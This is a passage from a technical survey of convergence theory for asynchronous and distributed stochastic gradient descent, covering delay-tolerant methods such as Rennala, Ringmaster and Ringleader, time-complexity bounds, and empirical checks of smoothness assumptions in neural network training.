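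For such data, Mishchenko and colleagues' bound on the squared gradient contains an extra term of order ζ², a limit on the squared difference between any worker's gradient and the overall one. In the example, ζ² is 1 and the squared gradient at the resting point is 0.64. Koloskova and colleagues remove this extra term by having the server assign each new task to a random worker, even a busy one, so that all workers contribute equally in the long run. Their theorem uses a constant learning rate, because shrinking late gradients would bring back the bias toward fast workers. However, tasks pile up at slow workers. Mishchenko and colleagues object that the slowest worker gets as much work as in synchronous training, so the method helps only if no worker is fundamentally slower than the others.

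### Delays that grow without limit

On a volunteer network, where people lend their computers and switch them off at will, delays may have no upper limit. *Taming Convergence for Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Unbounded Delay* (Zhang, Liu and Zhu, 2018) gives a condition on the delays under which asynchronous SGD still converges at a rate of o(1/√k) after k updates, meaning that the error eventually falls below any fixed multiple of 1/√k. If the batches grow during training, the rate improves to o(1/k).

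In *Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Large Delays*, Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues allow the delay to grow as any power of the number of updates n. The learning rate has to shrink like 1/n if the delay grows more slowly than n, like 1/(n log n) if it grows in proportion to n, and like 1/(n log n log log n) if it grows faster. The expected squared gradient then converges to zero along the whole run. This is stronger in one respect than the results above, because it covers the last weights as well as a randomly chosen point. The extra step in the proof is to show that one update changes the expected squared gradient by at most a constant multiple of the learning rate, which rules out the late spikes that Tsitsiklis and colleagues could not exclude.

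But the theorem gives no convergence rate, and the shrinking steps suggest that convergence could be extremely slow. Learning rates of 1/(n log n) add up to only 0.69 between update one million and update one trillion. A constant rate of 0.005 reaches the same total in about 140 updates. The theorem also assumes that a single bound on the expected squared size of the noisy gradients holds for all possible weights. Even (ab − 1)² violates this assumption, because its gradient grows without limit as the weights do.

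### A class in which every stationary point is optimal

For one class of losses, Zhou and colleagues proved that asynchronous SGD converges to a global minimum with probability one, even with such growing delays. They call a problem variationally coherent if

∇f(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0

for all weights x and all global minima x*, with equality only if x is itself a global minimum. A small step against the gradient then never leads away from any global minimum, which is the property that made stale gradients harmless in the convex case. All convex losses with a minimum have it, and so do some losses with a very uneven shape. The theorem also requires the search to stay inside a bounded convex region.

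The loss of a neural network will usually not be variationally coherent. If x lies on the line between two global minima, the directions from the two minima to x are opposite, so the two inequalities can both hold only as equalities, and x must be a global minimum too. In the two-neuron network for |z|, swapping the neurons turns one global minimum into another, but the point halfway between them is not a global minimum. The loss is therefore not variationally coherent, for the same reason that it is not convex.

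Zhou and colleagues tested their method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-convex test problem, with 1,001 variables and delays growing in proportion to n. They describe the function as variationally coherent, but it is not. If all the variables equal c, the function is 1,000 at c = 0, rises to 62,750 at c = ½, and falls to its minimum of zero at c = 1, so on part of that line a step against the gradient leads away from the minimum. The simulation therefore suggests that the method can work outside the class of functions for which they proved that it does. It also shows a risk of relying on the average of the weights along the run, which many convex theorems cover, when the loss is not convex. That average did worse than the worst of 100,000 individual runs.

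### Corners and saddles

All these theorems assume smoothness, except some of those for convex losses, but ReLU networks have corners. Near a corner, the gradient may never be small. For example, the slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, so no point near the minimum is ε-stationary for ε below 1. Theorists therefore look for points where zero lies between the slopes on the two sides. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Subgradient Methods for General Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, Kungurtsev, Egan and colleagues (2019) proved that asynchronous methods, including ones with momentum, converge in the limit on losses that are neither smooth nor convex, but they did not bound the number of updates. The virtual-weights proof does not carry over directly, because the gradient can change completely over a tiny distance across a corner.

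Delay does not make a strict saddle attractive, but it slows the escape. Near the saddle of (ab − 1)² at the origin, the sum u = a + b follows

u(t+1) = u(t) + 2ηu(t−τ).

At a learning rate of 0.05 without delay, each update multiplies u by 1.1, and u grows from one millionth to 1 in about 145 updates. With a delay of 10 updates, the factor drops to about 1.057 and the same growth takes about 250 updates.

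This calculation covers a single saddle with exact gradients, but a theorem for a whole run must handle many saddles in succession. *Escaping From Saddle Points Using Asynchronous Coordinate Gradient Descent* (2022) proves convergence to second-order stationary points when delays are bounded, with only a minor dependence on the number of weights. It describes this as the first such result for an asynchronous method that uses only gradients. The method updates individual weights, so the result does not directly cover asynchronous SGD, where each worker sends a noisy gradient for all the weights.

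Even a second-order guarantee would allow bad local minima, such as the two-neuron network that predicts 2/3 for every input. Workers that start from these weights compute gradients that are zero on average, so a delay of even 9,000 updates makes no difference. This run fully satisfies the general theorem for asynchronous SGD, which guarantees a small gradient but not a good solution.

If the loss also satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, a squared gradient norm of at most ε guarantees that the loss is within ε/(2μ) of its lowest possible value. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.05. For very wide networks, however, the known proofs show that the condition holds only in a ball around the starting weights. To use it, one would also have to prove that the weights stay in that ball despite delayed gradients. The general theorems do not prove this, because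 they do not bound how far the weights move from the start.

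## When is asynchronous training provably faster than waiting?

The bounds on asynchronous SGD for non-convex losses give the number of updates, not the training time. Suppose ten workers draw from the same data, and nine need 1 second per gradient while the tenth needs 100 seconds. With LΔ = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, synchronous SGD needs 1,100 steps and asynchronous SGD needs 11,000 updates. Each synchronous step takes 100 seconds because it waits for the slowest worker, so the run takes 110,000 seconds, or more than 30 hours. The asynchronous workers deliver about nine gradients per second and finish in 1,221 seconds, or about 20 minutes. Waiting for everyone is even slower than using a single fast worker, which needs 10,100 seconds.

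### Time complexity

*Optimal Time Complexities of Parallel Stochastic Optimization Methods* (Tyurin and Richtárik, 2023) bounds the time that training takes. In its model, worker i needs s_i seconds to compute each gradient, and sending takes no time. An algorithm chooses a worker, a set of weights and a start time, and receives the gradient s_i seconds later. It cannot start work in the past, so a worker's idle time is lost. The time complexity is the shortest time in which some algorithm can guarantee an ε-stationary point for every L-smooth loss with initial gap Δ and gradient noise σ².

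If synchronous SGD waits for all n workers, the slowest of which needs s_max seconds, its guaranteed time is, up to constants,

s_max (LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/(nε²)).

For plain asynchronous SGD with all n workers, divide the number of updates it needs by the number of gradients that arrive per second:

(nLΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/ε²) / (1/s_1 + … + 1/s_n).

The optimum has the same form, but it uses only the m fastest workers, with m chosen to make the time as short as possible:

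min over m of (mLΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/ε²) / (1/s_1 + … + 1/s_m).

Tyurin and Richtárik proved that no algorithm in a broad class can beat this time by more than a constant factor. The class contains every method that leaves a weight at zero until some gradient has a nonzero entry for that weight, including SGD and Adam when they start from zero.

For the ten workers, the optimum is 1,211 seconds, so plain asynchronous SGD is close to optimal. It does much worse in a cluster where one worker needs 1 second and 999 workers need 1,000 seconds each.

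| Method | Ten workers | Thousand workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone | 110,000 s | 110,000 s |
| Fastest worker alone | 10,100 s | 10,100 s |
| Plain asynchronous SGD | 1,221 s | 55,000 s |
| Optimum | 1,211 s | 10,100 s |

The 999 slow workers together deliver almost one gradient per second, nearly doubling the supply. But including them raises the number of gradients the bound requires from 10,100 to 110,000, because about half of all gradients are some 2,000 updates old when they arrive. The guaranteed training time therefore rises from about 10,100 seconds to about 55,000. Tyurin and Richtárik leave open whether a better analysis or different learning rates could improve the bound, so the 55,000 seconds is the best proved guarantee, not a measured running time.

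The formula also shows when another worker is worth having. Adding one to the m fastest increases the number of gradients needed by LΔ/ε and the supply by one gradient every s seconds. The total time falls only if

s < (m + σ²/ε) / (1/s_1 + … + 1/s_m).

If nine workers each take 1 second per gradient, adding a tenth worker helps if it takes less than about 12 seconds. If there is only one 1-second worker, the limit for a second worker is 101 seconds. More noise raises the limit because training then needs more gradients, so slower workers can still help.

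### Rennala: one batch at a time

The proof of the lower bound again uses a loss whose weights form a chain. A gradient computed at old weights cannot reveal the next weight in the chain, which suggests that a method can reach the bound by having all workers compute gradients at the newest weights. Tyurin and Richtárik built Rennala SGD on this idea.

The server sends the current weights to the workers. When a worker returns a gradient, the server adds it to the batch if it was computed at the current weights, and ignores it otherwise. Either way, the worker immediately starts another gradient at the current weights, so fast workers contribute many gradients to one batch and slow workers may contribute none. Once the batch contains σ²/ε gradients, the server averages them, takes one step and begins the next batch.

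In the examples, a batch needs 100 gradients. The nine fast workers produce 108 in 12 seconds, so 100 steps take about 1,200 seconds. The slow worker's gradient always arrives about eight steps late, and the server ignores it. In the cluster of a thousand, the fast worker fills each batch alone in 100 seconds, and the run takes about 10,000 seconds. Both times are close to the optimum, although Rennala never measures how fast any worker is. It needs an estimate of σ²/ε to set the batch size. Because of its constants, the theorem requires 2,400 steps here instead of 100, so the guaranteed times are much longer.

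*Tight Time Complexities in Parallel Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Computation Dynamics* (2024) extends the analysis to workers whose speed changes over time. The optimal time still depends on the assumptions about the loss. *Rennala MVR* (2026) achieves a better time by adding variance reduction, which requires the stronger smoothness assumption under which a single machine needs only about 1/ε^1.5 gradients.

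### Waiting for the right workers

Rennala never uses a stale gradient, so it counts as synchronous. Achieving the optimal training time therefore requires only that fast workers are not idle for long.

An even simpler method is nearly as fast. In *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?*, Begunov and Tyurin (2026) studied a server that updates the model using one gradient from each of the first m workers to finish and discards any that arrive late. Engineers already use this strategy, called backup workers. Tyurin and Richtárik had shown in 2023 that methods that start all workers together at every step have a worse time complexity than Rennala. Begunov and Tyurin proved that, with the best choice of m, this strategy's time complexity is worse by at most a factor of order log(n + 1). In the cluster of ten, waiting for the nine fast workers takes 1,211 seconds, exactly the optimum. In the cluster of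 a thousand, the best choice, m = 1, also achieves the optimum.

The logarithm matters in some clusters. Suppose 100 workers need 1, 2, 3, …, and 100 seconds, respectively, to compute a gradient. Waiting for the fastest m takes m seconds and yields m gradients, so the server receives at most one gradient per second and the run takes at least 10,100 seconds. The optimum uses the 32 fastest workers and takes about 3,250 seconds. This threefold difference counts as "nearly optimal" in the theory, but it would matter in a run that lasts weeks.

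Random fluctuations slow synchronous training by a similar factor. If every worker's time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 second, the slowest of 100 takes 5.2 seconds on average. Waiting for everyone still counts as nearly optimal in this case under Begunov and Tyurin's theorem, provided ε is small enough. When they measured gradient times for NanoGPT, a small language model, the fluctuations were negligible compared with the average.

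Asynchronous training can be faster than waiting for every worker by any factor, because the slowest worker can be arbitrarily slow. When worker speeds are fixed, it is faster than waiting for only the m fastest workers by at most a logarithmic factor, provided m is chosen well. But choosing m well requires knowing the speeds, and Begunov and Tyurin acknowledge that some situations still call for asynchronous methods.

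### Ringmaster: a limit on delay

Rennala wastes some work because a fast worker keeps computing at the old weights even when the gradients already received could have improved them, and every step discards the gradients still in progress. *Ringmaster ASGD* (Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2025) showed that a fully asynchronous method can also be optimal. The server applies each gradient on arrival if its delay is below a threshold R, and otherwise discards it. The worker then starts again from the current weights. With R = 1 the server accepts only fresh gradients, and with no threshold the method is plain asynchronous SGD.

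Their theorem guarantees an ε-stationary point within

8RLΔ/ε + 16σ²LΔ/ε²

updates. They set R = σ²/ε, which is 100 in the examples and is also the delay at which staleness starts to cost as much as noise. The first term is then 80,000 updates and the second is 160,000. A much larger threshold would let the first term dominate. A smaller one could reduce the total by at most a third, and the server would have to discard more gradients.

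A block of R updates takes at most about twice as long as a Rennala batch, or 24 seconds in the cluster of ten. Each worker may first have to finish one older gradient that the server rejects. Any gradient that a worker starts and finishes within the block has a delay below R, so the server accepts it. After finishing any older gradients, the workers therefore supply usable gradients as quickly as in Rennala.

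The slow worker in that cluster finishes after about 900 updates, so the server discards its gradient. A worker that needed 10 seconds would be about 90 updates late, and the server would use its gradients. In the cluster of a thousand, the fast worker makes 1,000 updates before any slow worker finishes, so the server rejects every slow gradient and training proceeds as if the fast worker were alone.

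Maranjyan and colleagues also describe a simpler optimal method that selects the best m workers at the start and runs plain asynchronous SGD on them. This method fails if a selected worker later slows down or disconnects. Ringmaster adapts because that worker's gradients then exceed the delay threshold. The threshold σ²/ε does not depend on the workers' speeds. A finer calculation that also optimises the constants does depend on them, and it gives R = 30 for the cluster of ten.

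A second version of Ringmaster interrupts workers as soon as their gradients become too old to use. Begunov and Tyurin object that current software does not allow this. The only option is to kill the process on the chip and restart it, which causes even longer delays.

Communication can also reverse the comparison. *Birch SGD* (2025) gives Ringmaster's time when each of n equal workers needs s seconds to compute a gradient and h seconds to communicate:

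(s + h)(LΔ/ε + σ²LΔ/(nε²)).

With ten workers, s = 1 and h = 10, this is 12,100 seconds. In Rennala, each worker could add up ten gradients before sending the sum. A batch would then take 10 seconds to compute and 10 to send, and 100 batches would take 2,000 seconds. The more frequent updates help only if sending them takes little time.

### A delay threshold for Muon

Muon is a recent optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix, then makes all the singular values of that matrix roughly equal so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update. The theorems on asynchronous SGD do not cover such updates. *Ringmaster LMO* (Sadiev, Maranjyan and colleagues, 2026) extends the delay threshold to them.

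A linear minimisation oracle (LMO) returns the update of length at most 1 that points most strongly against the momentum. Different ways of measuring length give different optimisers. Measuring length by the largest singular value gives Muon, the ordinary Euclidean length gives SGD with momentum and fixed-length steps, and the largest absolute entry gives a method that uses only the signs of the momentum.

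Sadiev and colleagues set the threshold to R = 1/α, where α is the weight of the newest gradient in the momentum. The server thus rejects gradients older than roughly the span over which the momentum averages. In the example, a run of 10,000 updates has α = 0.01 and R = 100, the same threshold as in Ringmaster. With Euclidean length, the guaranteed time matches the optimum. Nobody has proved a lower bound for Muon's own measure of length, even for synchronous training, so it is unknown whether the method is optimal in that case.

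The theorem also allows the curvature of the loss to grow with its gradient, instead of requiring a single smoothness constant L to bound it everywhere. A second version can be run without knowing the noise or the curvature. It raises the threshold to √k after k updates while shrinking the learning rate, but its guarantee is worse by logarithmic factors.

### When every worker has its own data

If each worker has its own data, the server cannot ignore the slow ones. Tyurin and Richtárik proved that the optimal time is then

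s_max LΔ/ε + s_avg σ²LΔ/(nε²),

where s_avg is the average of the s_i. For the cluster of ten, this is 10,000 + 10,900 = 20,900 seconds. That is 17 times the optimum for shared data, but still five times faster than waiting for one gradient from everyone at each step. In the cluster of a thousand, the optimum is 109,990 seconds, compared with 110,000 for waiting. Almost all the workers are equally slow, so asynchrony saves almost nothing.

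Tyurin and Richtárik's method for this case is Malenia SGD. As in Rennala, all workers compute at the current weights, and fast ones contribute many gradients. But the server first averages each worker's gradients separately and then averages the n results, so every worker has equal influence. If worker i has returned b_i gradients, the variance of the result is at most

(σ²/n²)(1/b_1 + … + 1/b_n).

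The server takes a step once this is small enough, at most ε in the noisy case. In the cluster of ten, a single gradient from the slow worker contributes 0.01, which already equals the limit, so the server waits for a second one. Each step takes 200 seconds, and 100 steps take 20,000. Rennala weights all gradients equally, which would reduce the variance much faster but would favour the fast workers' data.

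Maranjyan and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringleader ASGD*, found an asynchronous method with the same time complexity. Ringmaster's rule does not work here, because a worker that is always late would never contribute. Ringleader instead keeps a table with one average gradient per worker and proceeds in rounds:

1. The server collects gradients in the table, without changing the weights, until every worker has at least one entry.
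2. It averages the entries, makes an update and sends the new weights to the worker that completed the table.
3. As each of the other workers finishes its current gradient, the server adds that gradient to the worker's entry, makes another update from the whole table and sends the worker the new weights.
4. If a worker that already has new weights returns another gradient during this phase, the server saves it for the next round.

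Each round consists of exactly n updates and takes at most 2s_max seconds. No delay exceeds 2n − 2 updates, no worker is idle and no gradient is discarded. In the cluster of ten, Ringleader makes ten updates in at most 200 seconds, compared with one for Malenia. An earlier method also used a table but made an update after every gradient. Fast workers could make any number of updates while a slow worker's entry became outdated, and the guaranteed time was no better than for waiting.

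Ringleader's guarantee contains a smoothness constant that covers how each worker's loss changes, not just how their average changes. The method is optimal only if this constant is not much larger than L.

### Does it help if the data are similar?

In September 2026, Tyurin proved that the penalty for different data does not always shrink as the workers' losses become more alike. The result concerns convex losses whose average satisfies the PL condition with constant μ, and ε now stands for the expected squared distance to the best weights.

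The hard example has one weight per worker. Worker i's loss is

f_i(x) = (μ/2)‖x‖² − βφ_i x_i,

where φ_i is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The best value of x_i for the average loss is βφ_i/(nμ), and only worker i's data contain any information about φ_i. In t seconds that worker returns t/s_i noisy gradients, from which one can estimate x_i with a squared error of about σ²s_i/(n²μ²t). Adding up these errors shows that reaching a total of ε takes about

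s_avg σ²/(nμ²ε)

seconds. The constant β controls how much the workers' gradients differ, but it does not appear in this time. The second derivatives of the losses are identical. Making the losses more alike therefore does not remove the dependence on the average s_avg, and no randomised algorithm can avoid it.

However, the theorem applies only when ε is below a constant times β²/(μ²n²). As the losses become more similar, the penalty appears only at higher and higher accuracy. If β is small enough, the starting point x = 0 is already within the permitted error. Similarity can therefore still help when a rough solution is enough.

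Two assumptions together remove the penalty. Strong interpolation means all workers' losses have exactly the same set of minima, and the local PL condition means each worker's loss satisfies the PL condition with the same constant μ. Under these assumptions, and with convex losses, Tyurin proved that Rennala depends on the workers' speeds in the same way as for shared data, up to a logarithmic factor. Its average still favours the fast workers, but this bias does no lasting damage because every worker's gradients lead towards the same minima.

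Neither assumption is enough alone. Suppose one worker's loss is x_1²/2 and another's is x_2²/2. The minimum of their average, (0, 0), also minimises both losses, but the first worker's gradients contain no information about x_2, however fast it is. This pair satisfies only weak interpolation, which allows each worker's loss to have other minima. Now suppose the losses are x²/2 and 0.0001x²/2. Both have the same single minimum, but noise almost completely hides the gradient of the second, so if the fast worker has that loss, its gradients are of little use.

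Strong interpolation is a demanding assumption for neural networks because weights that fit one person's messages perfectly can still fail on another's. A network with enough weights might fit the messages on every phone at once, but that would give only weak interpolation. Tyurin sketches how the negative results might extend to non-convex losses, but the positive result relies on convexity.

### Experiments with small networks

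The experiments on these methods use small models and simulated delays. Maranjyan trained a two-layer ReLU network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and found that Ringmaster outperformed Rennala and asynchronous SGD with delay-dependent learning rates.

Maranjyan and Richtárik tested Ringleader on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. They simulated 100 workers, most of which held data mainly from one or two of the ten classes. The network had 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 weights. Over 30 repetitions, Ringleader reduced the squared gradient norm faster than Malenia, even though the two have the same time complexity. Maranjyan and Richtárik attribute this to Ringleader's more frequent updates. They do not report the accuracy of the trained networks.

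Sadiev and colleagues trained a small language model, with six layers of width 192. They computed the gradients on one A100 chip and simulated the timing of 8 or 32 workers. With 32 workers, Ringmaster's version of Muon reached the lowest training loss whether the workers' speeds were nearly equal or very different, and its lead was clearest when the slowest worker took 32 times as long as the fastest. The real chips they measured differed less, by a factor of about 15, from 14 milliseconds per gradient on an H100 to 215 on an old GTX 1080 Ti.

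The comparison with Rennala is also uneven, because Sadiev and colleagues tried four learning rates for Ringmaster on the language model but only one for Rennala. They ran each setting once. When they tuned both methods on a quadratic loss, Rennala matched Ringmaster when machine speeds differed most, and Ringmaster did slightly worse than the best alternatives when speeds were nearly equal. The simulated clock also leaves out communication time, which could outweigh the benefit of frequent updates on a real cluster.

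## Do real networks satisfy the assumptions of the theorems?

The theorems on non-convex training assume that a constant L bounds the curvature of the loss and a constant σ² bounds the gradient noise, and they guarantee a small gradient. Measurements on real networks often don't match these assumptions or the guarantee. The gradient can stay large, the noise can grow during training, and the curvature adjusts to the learning rate. Yet the loss curves of large models are surprisingly close to formulas derived for convex losses.

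### The loss levels off while the gradient stays large

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They used the standard schedule of 90 epochs (passes through the data), starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. During training they estimated the norm of the full gradient, which the theorems bound. The loss levelled off at each learning rate, but the gradient norm stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 throughout, so its square never fell far below 0.04. The gradient noise grew up to about threefold.

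This is compatible with the single-machine bound, which never falls below Lησ² at a constant learning rate η. But if L and σ² were fixed, a learning rate ten times smaller would make that minimum ten times smaller. The table gives approximate ranges from 90-epoch runs at constant rates.

| Learning rate | Norm of the full gradient | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4–0.5 | 3–4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6–1.2 | 8–10 |
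| 0.001 | 0.5–2 | 12–16 |

Smaller learning rates gave larger gradients, more noise and higher sharpness. This shows that L and σ² depend on the learning rate, but it does not refute the theorem. Extending the middle run to 300 epochs did not shrink the gradient either. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the gradient could reach zero. Networks can come much closer to fitting every example on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, which would explain the difference.

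A run can settle without reaching a stationary point if its weights cycle. The flattest minima of (ab − 1)² have a sharpness of 4, so gradient descent is stable there only for η below 0.5. At η = 0.55, a run from (1.1, 1.1) eventually alternates between about (1.12, 1.12) and (0.81, 0.81). Its loss alternates between 0.06 and 0.11, and its squared gradient norm stays at 0.60. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with sine functions. They also proved, without assuming a global smoothness constant, that the change in a network's time-averaged training loss goes to zero. The theorem guarantees that training settles in this average sense, but not that the loss is low.

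The gradient norm is also an imperfect measure of progress. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the layer before them. Multiplying the preceding layer's weights by ten changes no prediction but divides their gradient by ten. Defazio (2025) uses this property in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* to explain why the gradient norm of a language model with 120 million weights more than doubled towards the end of a training run on 200 billion tokens (word fragments).

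For a normalised layer with weights x, the gradient g is perpendicular to x. Each SGD step therefore adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of x, while weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖x‖². The two balance when

‖g‖/‖x‖ = √(2λ/η).

Reducing the learning rate a hundredfold raises this ratio tenfold. At the end of training the rate falls so fast that the actual ratio lags behind, but it still rises. Defazio found that shrinking the weight decay along with the learning rate removed most of the increase and also lowered the loss. A rising gradient norm therefore need not mean that training is going wrong. These norms come from batches of data and are mostly noise, so the full gradient may not have grown.

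### Curvature rises to meet the learning rate

In theory, one finds L first and then sets η to about 1/L. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, showed that in practice L also depends on η. When they trained networks with exact gradients, the sharpness tended to rise to about 2/η, the level above which gradient descent on a quadratic diverges, and then hover there.

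One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. After the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The loss then resumed its fall, with many small rises, whereas on a quadratic the swings would have grown forever. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate by a third at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately started climbing towards the new, higher limit.

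The single-machine proof breaks down at this edge. With exact gradients, smoothness guarantees

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖².

If L = 2/η, the guaranteed decrease is zero, however large the gradient. A smaller learning rate restores the guarantee but can make training very slow. In one comparison, a learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η needed 3,700 steps, while a larger one needed 1,000. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, an image classifier, by following the gradient in nearly infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The corresponding limit on the learning rate, 2 divided by the sharpness, fell from 0.32 to 0.0009.

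In the two-weight loss, swings can bring the sharpness down again. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4η²(ab − 1)², so the two weights become more equal in size as long as ab differs from 1, and minima with more equal weights are flatter. With η = 0.4, the sharpness limit is 5. In a run that starts at (1.5, 0.68), next to a minimum with sharpness 5.4, the product ab swings around 1 more and more widely, and the loss rises from 0.0004 to about 0.04 in 21 steps. By then the weights are more equal, the swings die down, and the run converges to a minimum with sharpness 4.7.

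This example explains what restrains sharpness but not why it tends to rise, which Cohen and colleagues do not know. They found that it rises less in very wide networks, which fits the theory that such networks behave almost like linear models. Lee and Lee (2026) show in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* that the rise also depends on the learning rate. They trained three small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, at learning rates from one ten-millionth to 1. At the lowest rates, the sharpness fell below its initial value and the loss barely moved in 200,000 steps. At intermediate rates, the sharpness grew and the loss dropped quickly. The sharpness became inversely proportional to the learning rate only at high rates. A fixed smoothness constant is therefore most realistic for runs that make little progress.

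Large models train on noisy gradients, where the sharpness settles below 2/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* by Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) offers an explanation. Let u be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Each step flips the sign of u, multiplies it by 1 + ηy and adds noise, so its mean square follows

E u² → (1 + ηy)² E u² + η²σ_u²,

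where σ_u² is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. Meanwhile, training pushes the sharpness up at a rate α, and the swings push it down at a rate βu²/2. The sharpness stops changing when E u² = 2α/β. Putting this into the first equation and ignoring the small term in y² gives

y = −ηβσ_u²/(4α).

Noise keeps the swings going even when the curvature alone would let them die out, which keeps the sharpness below the limit. Halving the batch size doubles the variance of the noise, and so doubles the gap between the sharpness and the limit. If η = 0.01 and the sharpness settles at 190 with batches of 256, the formula predicts 180 with batches of 128, provided α and β stay the same. Liao and colleagues report that measured gaps agree with the formula for several types of small network on CIFAR-10. Their proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes that one direction is clearly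 sharper than the rest.

Under SGD, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles at 2/η, where η is the learning rate. So the learning rate still controls curvature when gradients are noisy, but the sharpness of the full loss no longer shows the limit directly. With delayed gradients, the stability limit on a quadratic is lower still.

### Smoothness that varies with the gradient

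Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured smoothness in larger models. After each step, they divided the change in the gradient on one batch by the distance the weights had moved. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. The ratio stayed bounded but was often between 1,000 and 1,000,000. With L that large, setting η = 1/L would give learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. The ratio also rose when the learning rate fell, as the edge of stability would suggest.

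Tran and colleagues also compared the direction of each step with the gradient at the point it reached. If the usual descent proof explained training, moving further in the same direction would, on average, still lower the loss. In nearly every deep-learning run, it would have raised the loss. The step itself can still lower the loss. On the quadratic (a/2)x², for example, a step with η between 1/a and 2/a overshoots the minimum but ends at a lower loss than it started. The measurement suggests that networks train by bouncing between the walls of a narrow valley. The one exception was GPT-2 trained on a text collection called the Pile, and that run followed the same pattern as the others when they shuffled the data.

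A more realistic assumption lets the curvature grow with the gradient. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, apply it to each layer i separately:

‖∇_i f(X) − ∇_i f(Y)‖ ≤ (L⁰_i + L¹_i‖∇_i f(X)‖) ‖X_i − Y_i‖,

where X and Y are two settings of the weights, the subscript i picks out one layer, and each layer may have its own way of measuring length. Setting L¹_i to zero recovers a fixed smoothness constant. When they fitted the two constants to training runs of NanoGPT and of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the fixed part L⁰_i came out close to zero in every layer.

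If the fixed part is negligible, a step of length t changes a layer's gradient by at most a fraction L¹_i t of its size, however large the gradient is. That favours updates of a set length, such as Muon's. Earlier theorems for Muon and its relative Scion assumed one fixed L and gave tiny step sizes. Riabinin and colleagues derive step sizes close to those that practitioners had found by trial and error.

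However, the fixed part cannot be exactly zero, because then a layer whose gradient vanished at one point would have zero gradient everywhere. The fit describes the region that training passes through, where gradients stay well away from zero. Riabinin and colleagues need the condition to hold only between successive points of a run, but they have measured even this weaker condition only on particular runs and have not proved it for networks in general.

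### Loss curves that look convex

*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model training with a bound for SGD on convex losses. The bound allows losses with corners, covers the final weights instead of an average of the weights, and applies to any learning-rate schedule. Let D be the distance from the start to a minimum and G a limit on the typical size of a noisy gradient. Formulas in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) give a best guaranteed error after T = 100,000 steps of about 3.4DG/√T with a constant learning rate, 2.2DG/√T if the rate falls to zero over the last fifth of the run, and 2DG/√T if it falls steadily from the start.

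Real loss curves have the same shape as the bound. When the learning rate starts its final decline, both the bound and the loss of a Llama-type model with 210 million weights drop suddenly. The bound shows a clear drop only if the gradients do not shrink to zero, which fits the measurements on ResNet-101. The more usual kind of bound, on the best point of the run, does not reproduce the curves.

Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to choose learning rates when extending runs of 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000. For the extra steps, the bound gave a learning rate of 52.5% or 37.5% of the original value. This lowered the validation loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. Matching this small gain at the old rate would have taken 6–7% more training.

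Bu and colleagues turned the convex bound into a forecast. If the highest learning rate of a run is proportional to 1/√T, the final loss should follow

loss ≈ L_∞ + Q/√T,

where L_∞ and Q are constants fitted to earlier runs. They trained GPT-2 models with 0.1, 1 and 7 billion weights, in 240 runs of 100 to 500,000 steps. The formula became accurate after about 2,500 steps. It extrapolated to runs about 80 times longer, and a learning rate tuned on the smallest model worked on one 70 times larger. The formula also fitted published results for the Chinchilla language models, with between 0.07 and 12.6 billion weights, explaining at least 97.8% of the variation in loss at each size.

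### Convex along one path

*No Wrong Turns* by Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023) tests whether training steps point toward the final weights. They trained a network to find its final weights, then repeated exactly the same run and, at each step, compared the downhill direction on the current batch with the direction to those weights. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they match and negative if the step leads away from the final weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was never negative and mostly lay between 0.0075 and 0.02. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was above 0.0018 for most of training, with a few negative values. For a Transformer trained on the small WikiText-2 collection, it exceeded 0.05 after the second epoch.

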